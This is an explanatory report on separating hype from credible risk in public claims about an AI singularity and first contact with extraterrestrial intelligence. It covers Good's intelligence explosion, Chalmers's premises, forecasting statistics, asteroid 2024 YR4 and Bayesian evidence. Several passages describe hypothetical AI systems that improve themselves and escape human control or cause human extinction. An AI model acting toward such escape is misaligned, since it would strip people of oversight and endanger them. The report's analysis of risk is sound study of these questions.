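# Hype and credible risk in public debate about an AI singularity and first contact with extraterrestrial intelligence

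## What the two claims say and what hype means

An AI singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result. First contact is the first confirmed evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence, whether a signal, an artefact or a visit. Nobody has confirmed either. Both would matter a great deal, and people regularly announce that one or the other is close or has already happened. In 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI may already have reached the singularity, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

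For both events, the question is how to discuss them seriously without implying that they are about to happen, and what evidence would justify saying that they are. An enthusiast can overstate a claim, and a sceptic can reject a sound claim because it resembles overstated ones. Either mistake gives the public a wrong idea of the odds, so enthusiasts and sceptics have to meet the same standard.

### What "singularity" means

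The statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected such machines to design all their successors and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His best-known line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. The original sentence adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quotes the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Chalmers (2010) ends the quotation just before it in *The Singularity*.

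The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument whose premises critics can dispute one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, where "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. A critic can accept that machines will match people but reject the last step, which depends on Good's feedback loop, or can deny that intelligence is a single quantity comparable across systems,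 which Chalmers assumes for simplicity.

The intelligence explosion is often discussed alongside what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, which he points out is logically independent of it. Suppose that machines as able as human engineers need two years to double the speed of computers. Machines running at the doubled speed do the same work in one year, their successors do it in six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so infinitely many doublings occur within four years. Physics rules this out, so Chalmers sets aside the strict mathematical sense of "singularity". He also sets aside a loose sense that covers any rapid change with unpredictable consequences, and keeps Good's mechanism as the core meaning.

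Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined the singularity by the arrival of minds greater than human, after which human forecasts stop working. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four routes to it: superhumanly intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Two of the four enhance individual people, and Vinge thought that building on existing human minds was probably easier than building a mind from nothing.

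The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "singularity" famous. The opening chapter of his 2005 book, which The Kurzweil Library hosts, describes it as a coming period in which technology changes so quickly, and with an "impact so deep", that people can never return to living as they did before. Kurzweil emphasizes acceleration and gives no single moment at which the singularity happens. He also expects people to be part of the change, which his essay *Reinventing humanity* describes as a "merger of man and machine".

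The word "singularity" can mean a runaway process, a limit on prediction, a rate of change or a merging of people with computers. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools (accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion) and argued that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict. If technology follows smooth curves, as the accelerating change school holds, a forecaster can predict what computers will do in 2099. But that prediction is worthless if nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, as the event horizon school holds. The curve would also fail if machines that think at the speed of transistors took over the research, as the intelligence explosion school expects, because it was based on the pace of human researchers.

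Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report to policy makers from a London think tank, was more hopeful that the term is coherent. Amnon Eden found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account. That is probably right as a description of what the accounts share, but not everyone accepts all three. Eden himself cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, since on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones. Eden's other finding, more useful to a reader of news, is that the popular press confuses two scenarios that share the name, one in which artificial minds overtake people and may threaten them, and one in which people enhance themselves and escape disease and ageing. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made a similar complaint to Live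 Science in 2026, and he thinks the confusion with uploading human minds into computers is deliberate.

Crowcroft also objected to people who treat the singularity and AGI as the same thing. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ on which people it has to match. Chalmers's "AI" has to equal an average human, while Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, wants performance at least as good as the best human experts on ten tasks, including writing Oscar-quality screenplays. One system could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so "AGI has arrived" means little until the speaker names the test. Even a system that passed both would not amount to a singularity, because it would establish Chalmers's first premise and perhaps his second, but the amplification would still have to happen.

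From here on, "intelligence explosion" means Good's mechanism alone, and "singularity" means that mechanism together with the loss of prediction and control that Vinge described. Neither term covers Kurzweil's merger. Falling computer prices support a claim about acceleration, whereas a system that designs a markedly better successor, which then does the same, supports a claim about runaway improvement. A speaker who has only the first kind of evidence but says "singularity" is making the more dramatic claim without the evidence for it.

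### What counts as first contact

After a workshop in March 2018, the astronomer Frank Drake suggested a committee to agree on terms for SETI, the scientific search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Six researchers in the field served on it. Their report, *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018), defines a technosignature as any sign of technology that is not also a biosignature. A biosignature is evidence of life, intelligent or not, such as a by-product of metabolism. "Intelligence" means only the ability to engineer technology that astronomers might detect, so brilliant animals without machines would not count. "Extraterrestrial" excludes life that recently came from Earth, such as bacteria that a human lander had carried to Mars.

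Four different discoveries tend to end up under the headline "aliens found".

- **A distant signal.** This could be a beacon that somebody built in order to be noticed, or stray emissions such as radar. Wright and colleagues separate out the beacon with no content, which they call a "dial tone", because people may react quite differently to bare proof of existence than to a message.
- **An artefact.** The word suggests an object that someone can pick up, and a probe drifting through the Solar System would qualify. The committee also includes the waste heat of industry around another star, which nobody could get near.
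- **A visit.** Here a craft or its makers reach Earth. Most public talk of UFOs, or UAP (unidentified anomalous phenomena, the current official term), is about this. The committee's list has no entry for either term.
- **Microbial life.** A gas in a planet's atmosphere or a texture in a Martian rock might point to simple organisms. That would be a biosignature and a historic discovery, but it would not be first contact.

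Many of the stories that scientists themselves set off belong to the last group. Astronomers reported phosphine on Venus in 2020, and others reported dimethyl sulphide on the planet K2-18b in 2025. Both gases are associated with microbes on Earth. Neither group claimed to have found signs of intelligence, and other scientists disputed both reports. Stories about UAP start with an object or light that nobody has identified. "Unidentified" means only that the observer doesn't know what it is, which falls far short of showing that it is an extraterrestrial visitor.

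Even a real technosignature might be hard to identify. Wright and colleagues concede that the line between "natural" and "artificial" is unclear on Earth, where a beaver's dam and the tunnels under an anthill don't fit neatly into either category. They also concede that it is unclear how well people would recognise non-human engineering.

### Hype, credible risk and imminence

Almost every scientific claim generalises or predicts, and so goes beyond the evidence to some degree. In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (2022), the philosopher of science Kristen Intemann therefore argues that hype can't be defined as any claim that goes beyond the evidence. Intemann argues that whether exaggeration is a fault depends on the audience, and that deciding this takes two judgments. The first is about what the audience needs from the communication, which may be accuracy, something they can understand,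 or information that helps them predict and decide. The second is about how much evidence is enough, given what happens if the claim is wrong. For example, a funding panel can check what a researcher says about the promise of a project, but people who read the same words in a newspaper cannot.

Her examples show that hype requires little outright falsehood. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that Stanford researchers were "stunned" by a stem-cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient to walk. The trial had eighteen patients and could test only whether the treatment was safe. The article noted these limits but was framed in a way that suggested the treatment worked. Hype can also come from omission. Many news stories about athletes who had injections of platelet-rich plasma never claimed scientific support for the treatment, but they did not mention that clinical trials had failed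 to find any.

Intemann reserves "hype" for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated danger "alarmism". A single word works better for the two events here, because the promise and the threat rest on the same premise. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race as possible results of an intelligence explosion, so a speaker who overstates the likelihood of the explosion overstates both the promise and the threat. Here, hype means a public claim that overstates how likely, near or large something is, relative to the evidence.

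Still, Intemann has a reason for keeping the two apart. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that bisphenol A, a chemical leaching from plastic cages, damaged the eggs of her mice, and she later warned the public about baby bottles. Her evidence about humans was thin, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks the warning may have been reasonable, since a false alarm would have been much less serious than harm to infants. A warning based on modest evidence is therefore not hype in itself, but it becomes hype when the speaker presents that evidence as strong or says that a possible harm will happen.

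Intemann accepts that, under this approach, people with different values can disagree about whether a statement is hype, and that counting words won't settle the disagreement. She discusses a survey of North American press coverage of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, in which 61.4% of articles discussed risks or uncertainties as well as benefits. Although these articles covered both sides, many dwelt on designer babies and so drew attention away from nearer problems such as edits in the wrong place. An article on AI that gives equal room to utopia and extinction can have the same flaw if both halves assume that the singularity is close.

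This report uses two more terms to separate a claim's seriousness from its timing. A credible risk is a harm with a stated mechanism and enough evidence to give it a probability too high to ignore, whenever it might occur. An imminence claim is a claim that an event will happen soon or has begun.

For the singularity: *AI systems that improve their own design could escape human control, and the chance is high enough to prepare for. It does not follow that the process has started.*

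For first contact: *A telescope could pick up a transmitter near another star, and it makes sense to decide beforehand who would check the signal. Nobody has evidence that this will happen soon.*

Chalmers held a position of this kind in 2010. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Critics often fail to refute the singularity because they attack a claim that no careful author made. Eden found that they regularly attack the plot of *The Terminator*, with its hateful robots, although nearly all serious writers on the subject reject that story and worry about machines that are indifferent to people. Yudkowsky complained that readers of third-hand newspaper summaries learn none of the three theses and come away thinking only that some "crazy nerds" have founded a religion. Critics can still have good objections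 to the theses themselves, but those objections have to address Good's mechanism or Chalmers's premises.

### How to read a forecast with dates in it

A probability is a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how confident someone is that something will happen. For an event without precedent, it cannot come from counting earlier cases, but we can still check the forecaster's record over many predictions. About one in five of the things that a good forecaster calls 20% likely should happen.

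A forecast of when an event will happen spreads the probability over many dates. The figures below are an invented example for an event that the forecaster thinks may never happen.

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 20% | 20% |
| 2032–2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2037–2041 | 10% | 45% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 55% |
| 2047–2100 | 25% | 80% |
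| After 2100, or never | 20% | |

The median date is the one by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, which here is around 2044. The modal date is the single most likely one, and it falls in 2027–2031, since no other five-year period has as much as 20%. The row for 2047–2100 is bigger only because it covers 54 years. The median and modal dates are about fifteen years apart in the same forecast. A reporter who writes that the forecaster's "most likely date" is around 2029 is correct, but most readers will think the forecaster expects the event by then, when the forecaster gives four-to-one odds against it.

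A condition can also move the date, even when the forecaster has learned nothing new. If the forecaster assumes the event happens by 2100, the last row drops out, the other figures grow in proportion, and the median shifts earlier, to about 2039. A writer can also use this table selectively to play the event down, by reporting the 80% chance that nothing happens before 2032 and leaving out the better-than-even chance that it happens by the end of 2046.

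## Separating whether, how likely, when and how bad

A dated forecast gives the chance of an event in each period. It leaves out how much harm the event would do and how long people would need to prepare, and public argument tends to run all of this together. Someone who says "AI could wipe us out" may mean only that nothing in physics forbids it, or may mean that people have a few years left. A claim about a rare event can contain up to five statements, and each needs its own evidence:

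1. The event is possible.
2. It has a particular probability.
3. That probability covers the time up to a particular date.
4. The event would do a particular amount of damage.
5. Preparing for it would take a particular length of time.

The most common mistake is to infer that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible and would be terrible. How bad a disaster would be has no bearing on when it will happen. An asteroid several kilometres across would do the same damage next year as in five million years. But the worse a disaster would be, the smaller the probability at which it deserves attention, so people who take a risk seriously often sound urgent, and listeners mistake the urgency for a claim that the disaster is near.

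Sceptics make the same kind of mistake in the other direction when they treat "not soon" as "never", or "unlikely" as "not worth preparing for". A report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, said that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible", which combines a claim about timing with a much stronger claim about possibility. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's complaint, from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), that the report gave no argument for the stronger claim.

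The same confusion affects talk of first contact. A signal could arrive tonight, but that has been true every night for the past sixty years, and no signal has been confirmed in that time.

### A steady chance of 1% a year

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in any year, however many years have passed without it. The chance that it doesn't happen in one year is 0.99, and the chance that it doesn't happen in *n* years is 0.99ⁿ. The chance that it happens within *n* years is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

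| Years from now | Chance that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year until it happens, the median date is 69 years away. The single most likely year is the first, even though the odds against the event happening then are 99 to 1. For the event to happen first in year *n*, it must not happen in any earlier year, so the chance for that year is 1% × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. That comes to 1% for the first year, 0.99% for the second, about 0.5% for the sixty-ninth and 0.37% for the hundredth.

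The first year would also be the most likely if the yearly chance were far smaller. The astronomer Martin Rees, writing in the New Statesman (2014), put the rate of globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one every ten million years or so, which gives a person a few chances in a million of dying that way. If that rate is constant, the median date for the next impact is about seven million years off, and the most likely year is still the coming one. The public can therefore learn almost nothing about how worried to be from the most likely year. A writer who names one, as in the title of the scenario *AI 2027*, should also give the probability for that year and the median date.

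The yearly chance of a real event is rarely exactly constant. For an intelligence explosion, it depends on research and investment, so it could rise as AI systems improve or fall if a line of research stalls. If it starts near zero and rises, the most likely year for an intelligence explosion is some way off. A constant chance is a somewhat better model for detecting an extraterrestrial radio signal, if astronomers keep searching at the same rate.

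If the chance is the same every year, the event also never becomes "overdue". After fifty years without it, the median date is still 69 years ahead. But if nobody knew the true rate to begin with, those fifty years are evidence that it is low.

### When a precaution pays

People who use weather forecasts have a rule for deciding when to act, and it doesn't require the event to be likely. Suppose that gritting a town's roads overnight costs $4,000, and that a snowy morning on ungritted roads costs the town $1 million. If the town grits, it pays $4,000 whether or not snow falls. If it doesn't, it loses on average the probability of snow times $1 million. Gritting is cheaper in the long run whenever the probability is above 4,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.4%. In general, a precaution pays when

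*p* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is the probability of the event, *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss that the precaution prevents. If gritting prevented only half of the damage, the threshold would double to 0.8%.

A town can send a crew to grit its roads when the chance of snow is 2% without predicting that it will snow. Over fifty such nights, the town spends $200,000 on grit and avoids, on average, one loss of $1 million. That saving makes the policy right, even though forty-nine of the fifty trips look unnecessary the next morning.

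People who have sat through several false alarms are less likely to act on the next public warning, a problem that doesn't arise when gritting roads. A warning service can therefore do better by waiting until the probability is somewhat above *C* / *L*. Someone who believes a danger is real has the same practical reason to avoid announcing dates that the evidence can't support.

The rule gives every precaution its own threshold. Deciding in advance who would check a possible alien signal takes a few meetings, so even a very small chance of a signal justifies it. Stopping AI research worldwide would cost a great deal, so it would need a much stronger case. Much of the quarrel about AI risk is about *C*. Russell quotes with approval Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic, and differ only in which they mention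 first. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Russell asks for much more than this. Russell wants the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build ones that work out what people prefer. Hanson is right that the two requests differ. A small chance of disaster can justify paying a few researchers, but rebuilding an industry needs a higher probability or good evidence that the rebuilding would prevent the loss.

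### How long preparation takes

In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares superintelligent AI to a superior alien civilisation that emails humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." As TIME recounts it, humanity sends an automatic reply saying that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell had used an earlier version in a 2014 article for The Independent, written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, in which the aliens promise to arrive in "a few decades" and humanity offers to leave the lights on. Nobody who received such a message would treat a thirty-year wait as a reason to do nothing.

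Russell makes the same point without mentioning aliens in his answer to Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, Russell replies, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to begin depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. Russell wanted work on superintelligence to start at once, even though he expected it to take about eighty years to arrive, a timeline he called more conservative than that of a typical AI researcher.

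In the 1% example, suppose that preparation takes twenty years. If people start today, there is an 18% chance that the event arrives before they are ready. If they wait ten years, the chance is 26%. Each year of delay adds nearly a percentage point to the chance of being unprepared, even though the median date is 69 years away, 49 years more than preparation takes.

The email makes the arrival certain and gives it a rough date, so only the preparation remains in question. This makes it a good answer to people who say superintelligent AI is too far off to worry about, but it does not answer those who doubt that such AI will come at all.

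Hanson objects to the comparison for a different reason. He argues that a known asteroid has a size and an orbit, whereas a warning about distant AI specifies neither the thing nor how it will interact with people. He likens it to hearing about nuclear weapons in 1500, when the best course was to build up general resources and wait to learn more. This is a serious objection to detailed plans for machines that nobody can yet describe, but it was stronger when he made it. Unlike people in 1500, researchers now have capable systems to experiment on, although those systems may differ from the ones that matter most.

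Russell later became more worried about the timing. He told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. He took some comfort that, as he put it, "humanity returned to the office" in response to a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers using the ATLAS telescope in Río Hurtado, Chile, discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide and soon found that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032* gave the energy of an impact as 7.7 megatons, enough to wreck a city but far too little to threaten civilisation. The public had a date, a measured probability and an estimate of the damage, which nobody can yet offer for a singularity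 or for first contact.

Astronomers grade such objects on the Torino scale, a 0-to-10 scale that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. (The Loeb scale for suspected alien artefacts is based on its format.) A rating combines the likelihood of a collision with its consequences but, as NASA explains, does not reflect the time remaining. Levels 3 and 4 both mean a 1% or greater chance of a collision, which would cause local destruction at level 3 and regional devastation at level 4. Timing affects only the advice attached to each level. At level 3, the rating 2024 YR4 held, the advice is that the public should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. At higher levels, governments may need contingency plans for a possible regional disaster within a decade (level 5) or a possible global catastrophe within three decades (level 6) or a century (level 7).

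Astronomers have also softened their wording. They used to describe a level 2 object as "meriting concern" and now describe it as meriting only the attention of astronomers, according to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*.

Separate rules determine who does what. In 2017 two international groups whose work the United Nations supports, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), proposed these thresholds in their *Status report* (2017):

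| Action | Chance of impact | Time to impact | Size of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | above 1% | any | above 10 m |
| Plan a space mission | above 1% | within 50 years | above 50 m |
| Prepare people on the ground | above 10% | within 20 years | above 20 m |

Mission planning starts at a lower probability and further in advance than preparation on the ground, because a spacecraft takes longer to get ready. The two groups described the 1% warning level as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late.

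The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 reached 1.2% in late January 2025, so IAWN issued a warning. On 6 February the European Space Agency (ESA) put it at 1.8% and told the public that the figure would probably rise before it fell, if the asteroid followed the usual pattern. On 18 February NASA (2025) raised its estimate to 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA (2025) calculated 2.8% on the same day, just above the 2.7% that the much larger asteroid Apophis had briefly reached in 2004. CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032* omitted the size condition and called NASA's figure the highest probability ever assigned.

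NASA's estimate fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% the day after that. By 23 February it was 0.004%, or one chance in 26,000, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), and the asteroid went back to level 0.

The rise was normal because of the way astronomers calculate the chance of impact. Early observations leave a wide region where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the chance is roughly the share of that region that Earth fills. As a simplified example, suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long that crosses Earth. Earth is about 12,756 kilometres across, so it takes up 1.3% of the line. If better observations cut the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, Earth's share rises to 3.2%. When further observations shorten the line so that it no longer crosses Earth, the share drops to zero.

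The increase was informative, because observations that could have ruled out an impact had not done so. But it was no reason to expect the probability to keep rising. A properly calculated 3% chance already accounts for what later observations might show, and in about 97 of 100 such cases it eventually falls to zero.

When 2024 YR4 faded from view in spring 2025, it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon on the same date in 2032. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that those observations ruled out a collision. The asteroid will pass more than 20,000 kilometres from the Moon.

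### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

The threshold *C* / *L* shrinks as the loss grows. If the loss has no upper limit, any probability above zero seems to justify any cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue.

In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward the next day. Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. He measures value in happy days, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion of having them and keeping his promise. So the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which makes the expected gain 100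 days, compared with the one day Pascal would give up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a similar charge against people who want to make AI-caused extinction a global priority. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. On this reasoning, an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the risk outranks every other problem however unlikely it is. They add that anyone who truly accepted this should want to stop all AI research and perhaps even to bomb data centres, but most AI researchers want neither.

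Philosophers have offered several ways out of the mugging. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, finds one in Bostrom's own dialogue, where Pascal says early on that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100, and the mugger does not object. If Pascal's confidence in a promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Hanson proposed a similar "leverage penalty", by which a person's claim to control the fate of a vast number of people becomes less probable as the number grows. Yudkowsky replied, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, that the penalty could make people dismiss such a claim even when they had good enough evidence to act on it. In Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), which continues the story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in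 his own calculations of expected value.

Defenders of work on AI risk mostly deny that the problem applies to them. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, to voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, yet few people think that voters are victims of a mugging. Similarly, one person's chance of preventing a disaster can be minute even when the chance of the disaster is not. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* challenges the defence at this point, with a mugger who asks for a pint in a present-day pub. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute but realistic chance that an everyday act changes it, so replies that depend on the absurdity of the original mugger's story don't work against him. The voting comparison is therefore a better defence of a government programme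 large enough to noticeably reduce a risk than of a single person's sacrifice.

One way to test an argument is to leave out the astronomical numbers and see whether it still holds. Rees's asteroid has a one in ten million chance of hitting each year. If it killed a billion people, that would average a hundred deaths a year, enough to justify some spending on telescopes without counting future generations. A 1% chance of a disaster that killed millions would also pass easily. The mugger's offer fails because his probability is a hundred trillion times smaller than 1% and only the size of the reward makes up for it.

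Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager therefore holds only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is very low. It fails if the chance is several per cent. They call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", mainly because AI systems rely on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and would do so until the whole economy ran without human labour. If they are right, the risk deserves some research and not much more, which is what they recommend.

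### Forecasts too uncertain to plan around

Richards and colleagues also argue that unknowns multiply so fast in long-range AI forecasts that the forecasts are not useful for planning, while governments and researchers have limited time and money for existing harms such as surveillance and disinformation. They prefer to watch for "checkpoints", developments that would show the danger becoming real, such as a fully automated supply chain or AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

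The uncertainty also counts against confident dismissal. If nobody can forecast AI decades ahead, nobody can be sure that catastrophe is extremely unlikely over the same period. Richards and colleagues can reply that anyone can observe today that AI depends on people. That is a fair reason to think the danger is not immediate, but it is weaker evidence about 2050. A wide range of possible dates also includes early ones, so a forecaster who becomes less certain may have to raise the probability assigned to the next ten years.

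Checkpoints are still a sensible idea, and the asteroid thresholds work similarly. IAWN watches the sky and acts when an object crosses a threshold it set in advance, rather than planning for a particular impact decades ahead. This works for asteroids because an orbit usually gives years of notice. An AI checkpoint is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the harm occurs. If a safeguard takes ten years to develop and the checkpoint gives three years' notice, work on the safeguard has to begin at least seven years before anyone reaches the checkpoint. Russell worries that an intelligence explosion might give no notice at all. He wrote that if one began before people knew how to control machines only slightly more capable than themselves, they "would have no time left".

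## How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

A checkpoint or a telescope alert is useful only if people can tell a true report from a false one. For claims about rare events, sceptics usually rely on the astronomer Carl Sagan's rule that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The rule is right, but it doesn't define "extraordinary", so people can use it to dismiss almost anything. Probability theory provides an exact version that constrains sceptics as much as enthusiasts.

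### From Hume to Sagan

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* (1748) that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argued that people trust witnesses because experience shows they are usually right. If a witness reports something that hardly ever happens, experience also counts against the report, and the more unusual the event, the weaker the testimony becomes. When someone reports a miracle, such as a dead man returning to life, Hume says the listener should ask whether it would be stranger for the witness to be lying or mistaken than for the dead man to have risen, and reject the stranger possibility.

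Hume also discussed an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. He thought the prince "reasoned justly", although the accounts were true. It can be reasonable to ask for strong evidence for a claim that turns out to be true.

In *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagines an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white ball. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says it was white. In 10,000 such draws, about 10 balls are white, and the witness correctly reports 9 of them. The other 9,990 are black, and the witness falsely calls about 999 of them white. Only 9 of the 1,008 reports of a white ball are true, which is less than 1%. If the urn held a million balls, only one of them white, and the witness were just as reliable, about 9 in a million such reports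 would be true.

Sagan's wording also has a long history. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, found that Benjamin Bayly had asked for "a very extraordinary proof" of very extraordinary matters in 1708. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi published a version in 1975 that used "proof" instead of "evidence", and said he had adapted the idea from Hume and Laplace. A post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, traces Sagan's version to the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. He repeated it in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing levitation, alien visits and other paranormal claims. But Sagan didn't want scientists to ignore such claims. The geologist David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that Sagan thought scientists' "opposition to novelty"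 was as much a problem as public gullibility.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Bayes's rule says how evidence should change them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are those after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Laplace's witness says "white" 90% of the time when the ball is white and 10% of the time when it is black, a ratio of 9, so prior odds of 1 to 999 become posterior odds of 9 to 999.

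Now take a claim with a prior probability of one in a million, and suppose that somebody finds evidence 1,000 times more probable if the claim is true. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 999,999, or a probability of about 0.1%. Other likelihood ratios give these results for the same prior:

| Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002% |
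| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% |

A newspaper could correctly report the second row as either "new evidence makes the claim a thousand times more likely" or "the claim is almost certainly false". A probability of 0.1% may still justify a cheap precaution under the rule that compares the cost of acting with the loss, but it cannot justify announcing that the event has happened.

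The likelihood ratio depends as much on the other explanations as on the claim. No probability is higher than 1, so evidence can have a ratio of a million only if it would turn up no more than about once in a million times when the claim is false. Even a clear photograph of a strange craft has a low ratio if hoaxers and camera faults regularly produce such photographs.

This also explains why people rightly believe some very improbable things on one person's word. Suppose a lottery has 100,000 tickets, and Laplace's witness says that number 256 won. The prior odds are 99,999 to 1 against. But if another number had won, the witness would say 256 only by making a mistake and also picking 256 out of all the wrong numbers, which would happen about once in a million draws. The likelihood ratio is about 900,000, and the posterior probability that 256 won is 90%. Reports of alien craft are more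 like the urn, because many different mistakes, about planets, balloons and aircraft, can lead people to make the same report.

If separate pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply. Two pieces with a ratio of 1,000 each raise the probability of the one-in-a-million claim to 50%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. But independent evidence is hard to get, and it is easy to assume wrongly that evidence is independent. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* discusses the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported evidence from nine studies that people can sense the future. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty, so a report of a significant result has a ratio of 20 at most. Nine independent results of that strength would have a combined ratio of about 500 billion, enough to overcome almost any prior. Few scientists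 were persuaded, with good reason, because nine studies by one researcher can all go wrong in the same way.

A prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. If someone says that a singularity or an alien signal is impossible, and means it literally, no future observation gives that person a reason to change their mind.

### Where a prior comes from when nothing has happened yet

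A doctor can estimate the prior probability of a disease from the number of patients who have had it. A singularity and first contact have no confirmed cases, which makes high rates unlikely but leaves a wide range of low rates possible. If astronomers had had a 5% chance of detecting a signal in each of the past sixty years, they would have had only about a 5% chance of finding nothing. With a 1% yearly chance, they would have had about a 55% chance of finding nothing, and with a one-in-a-billion yearly chance, finding nothing would have been practically certain. The lack of a detection is therefore evidence against a 5% yearly chance, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from one in a billion.

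Forecasters also look at the record of false alarms, which mainly bears on the likelihood ratio because it shows how often people announce an event that hasn't happened. Hume observed that if two young people of similar rank met twice, the whole neighbourhood would say they were going to marry, because people enjoy being first with the news. Sensible people therefore ignored such rumours until they had better evidence, but they didn't conclude that nobody ever marries. Similarly, a long run of mistaken announcements is a reason to distrust the next one, but a much weaker reason to think that the event can't occur.

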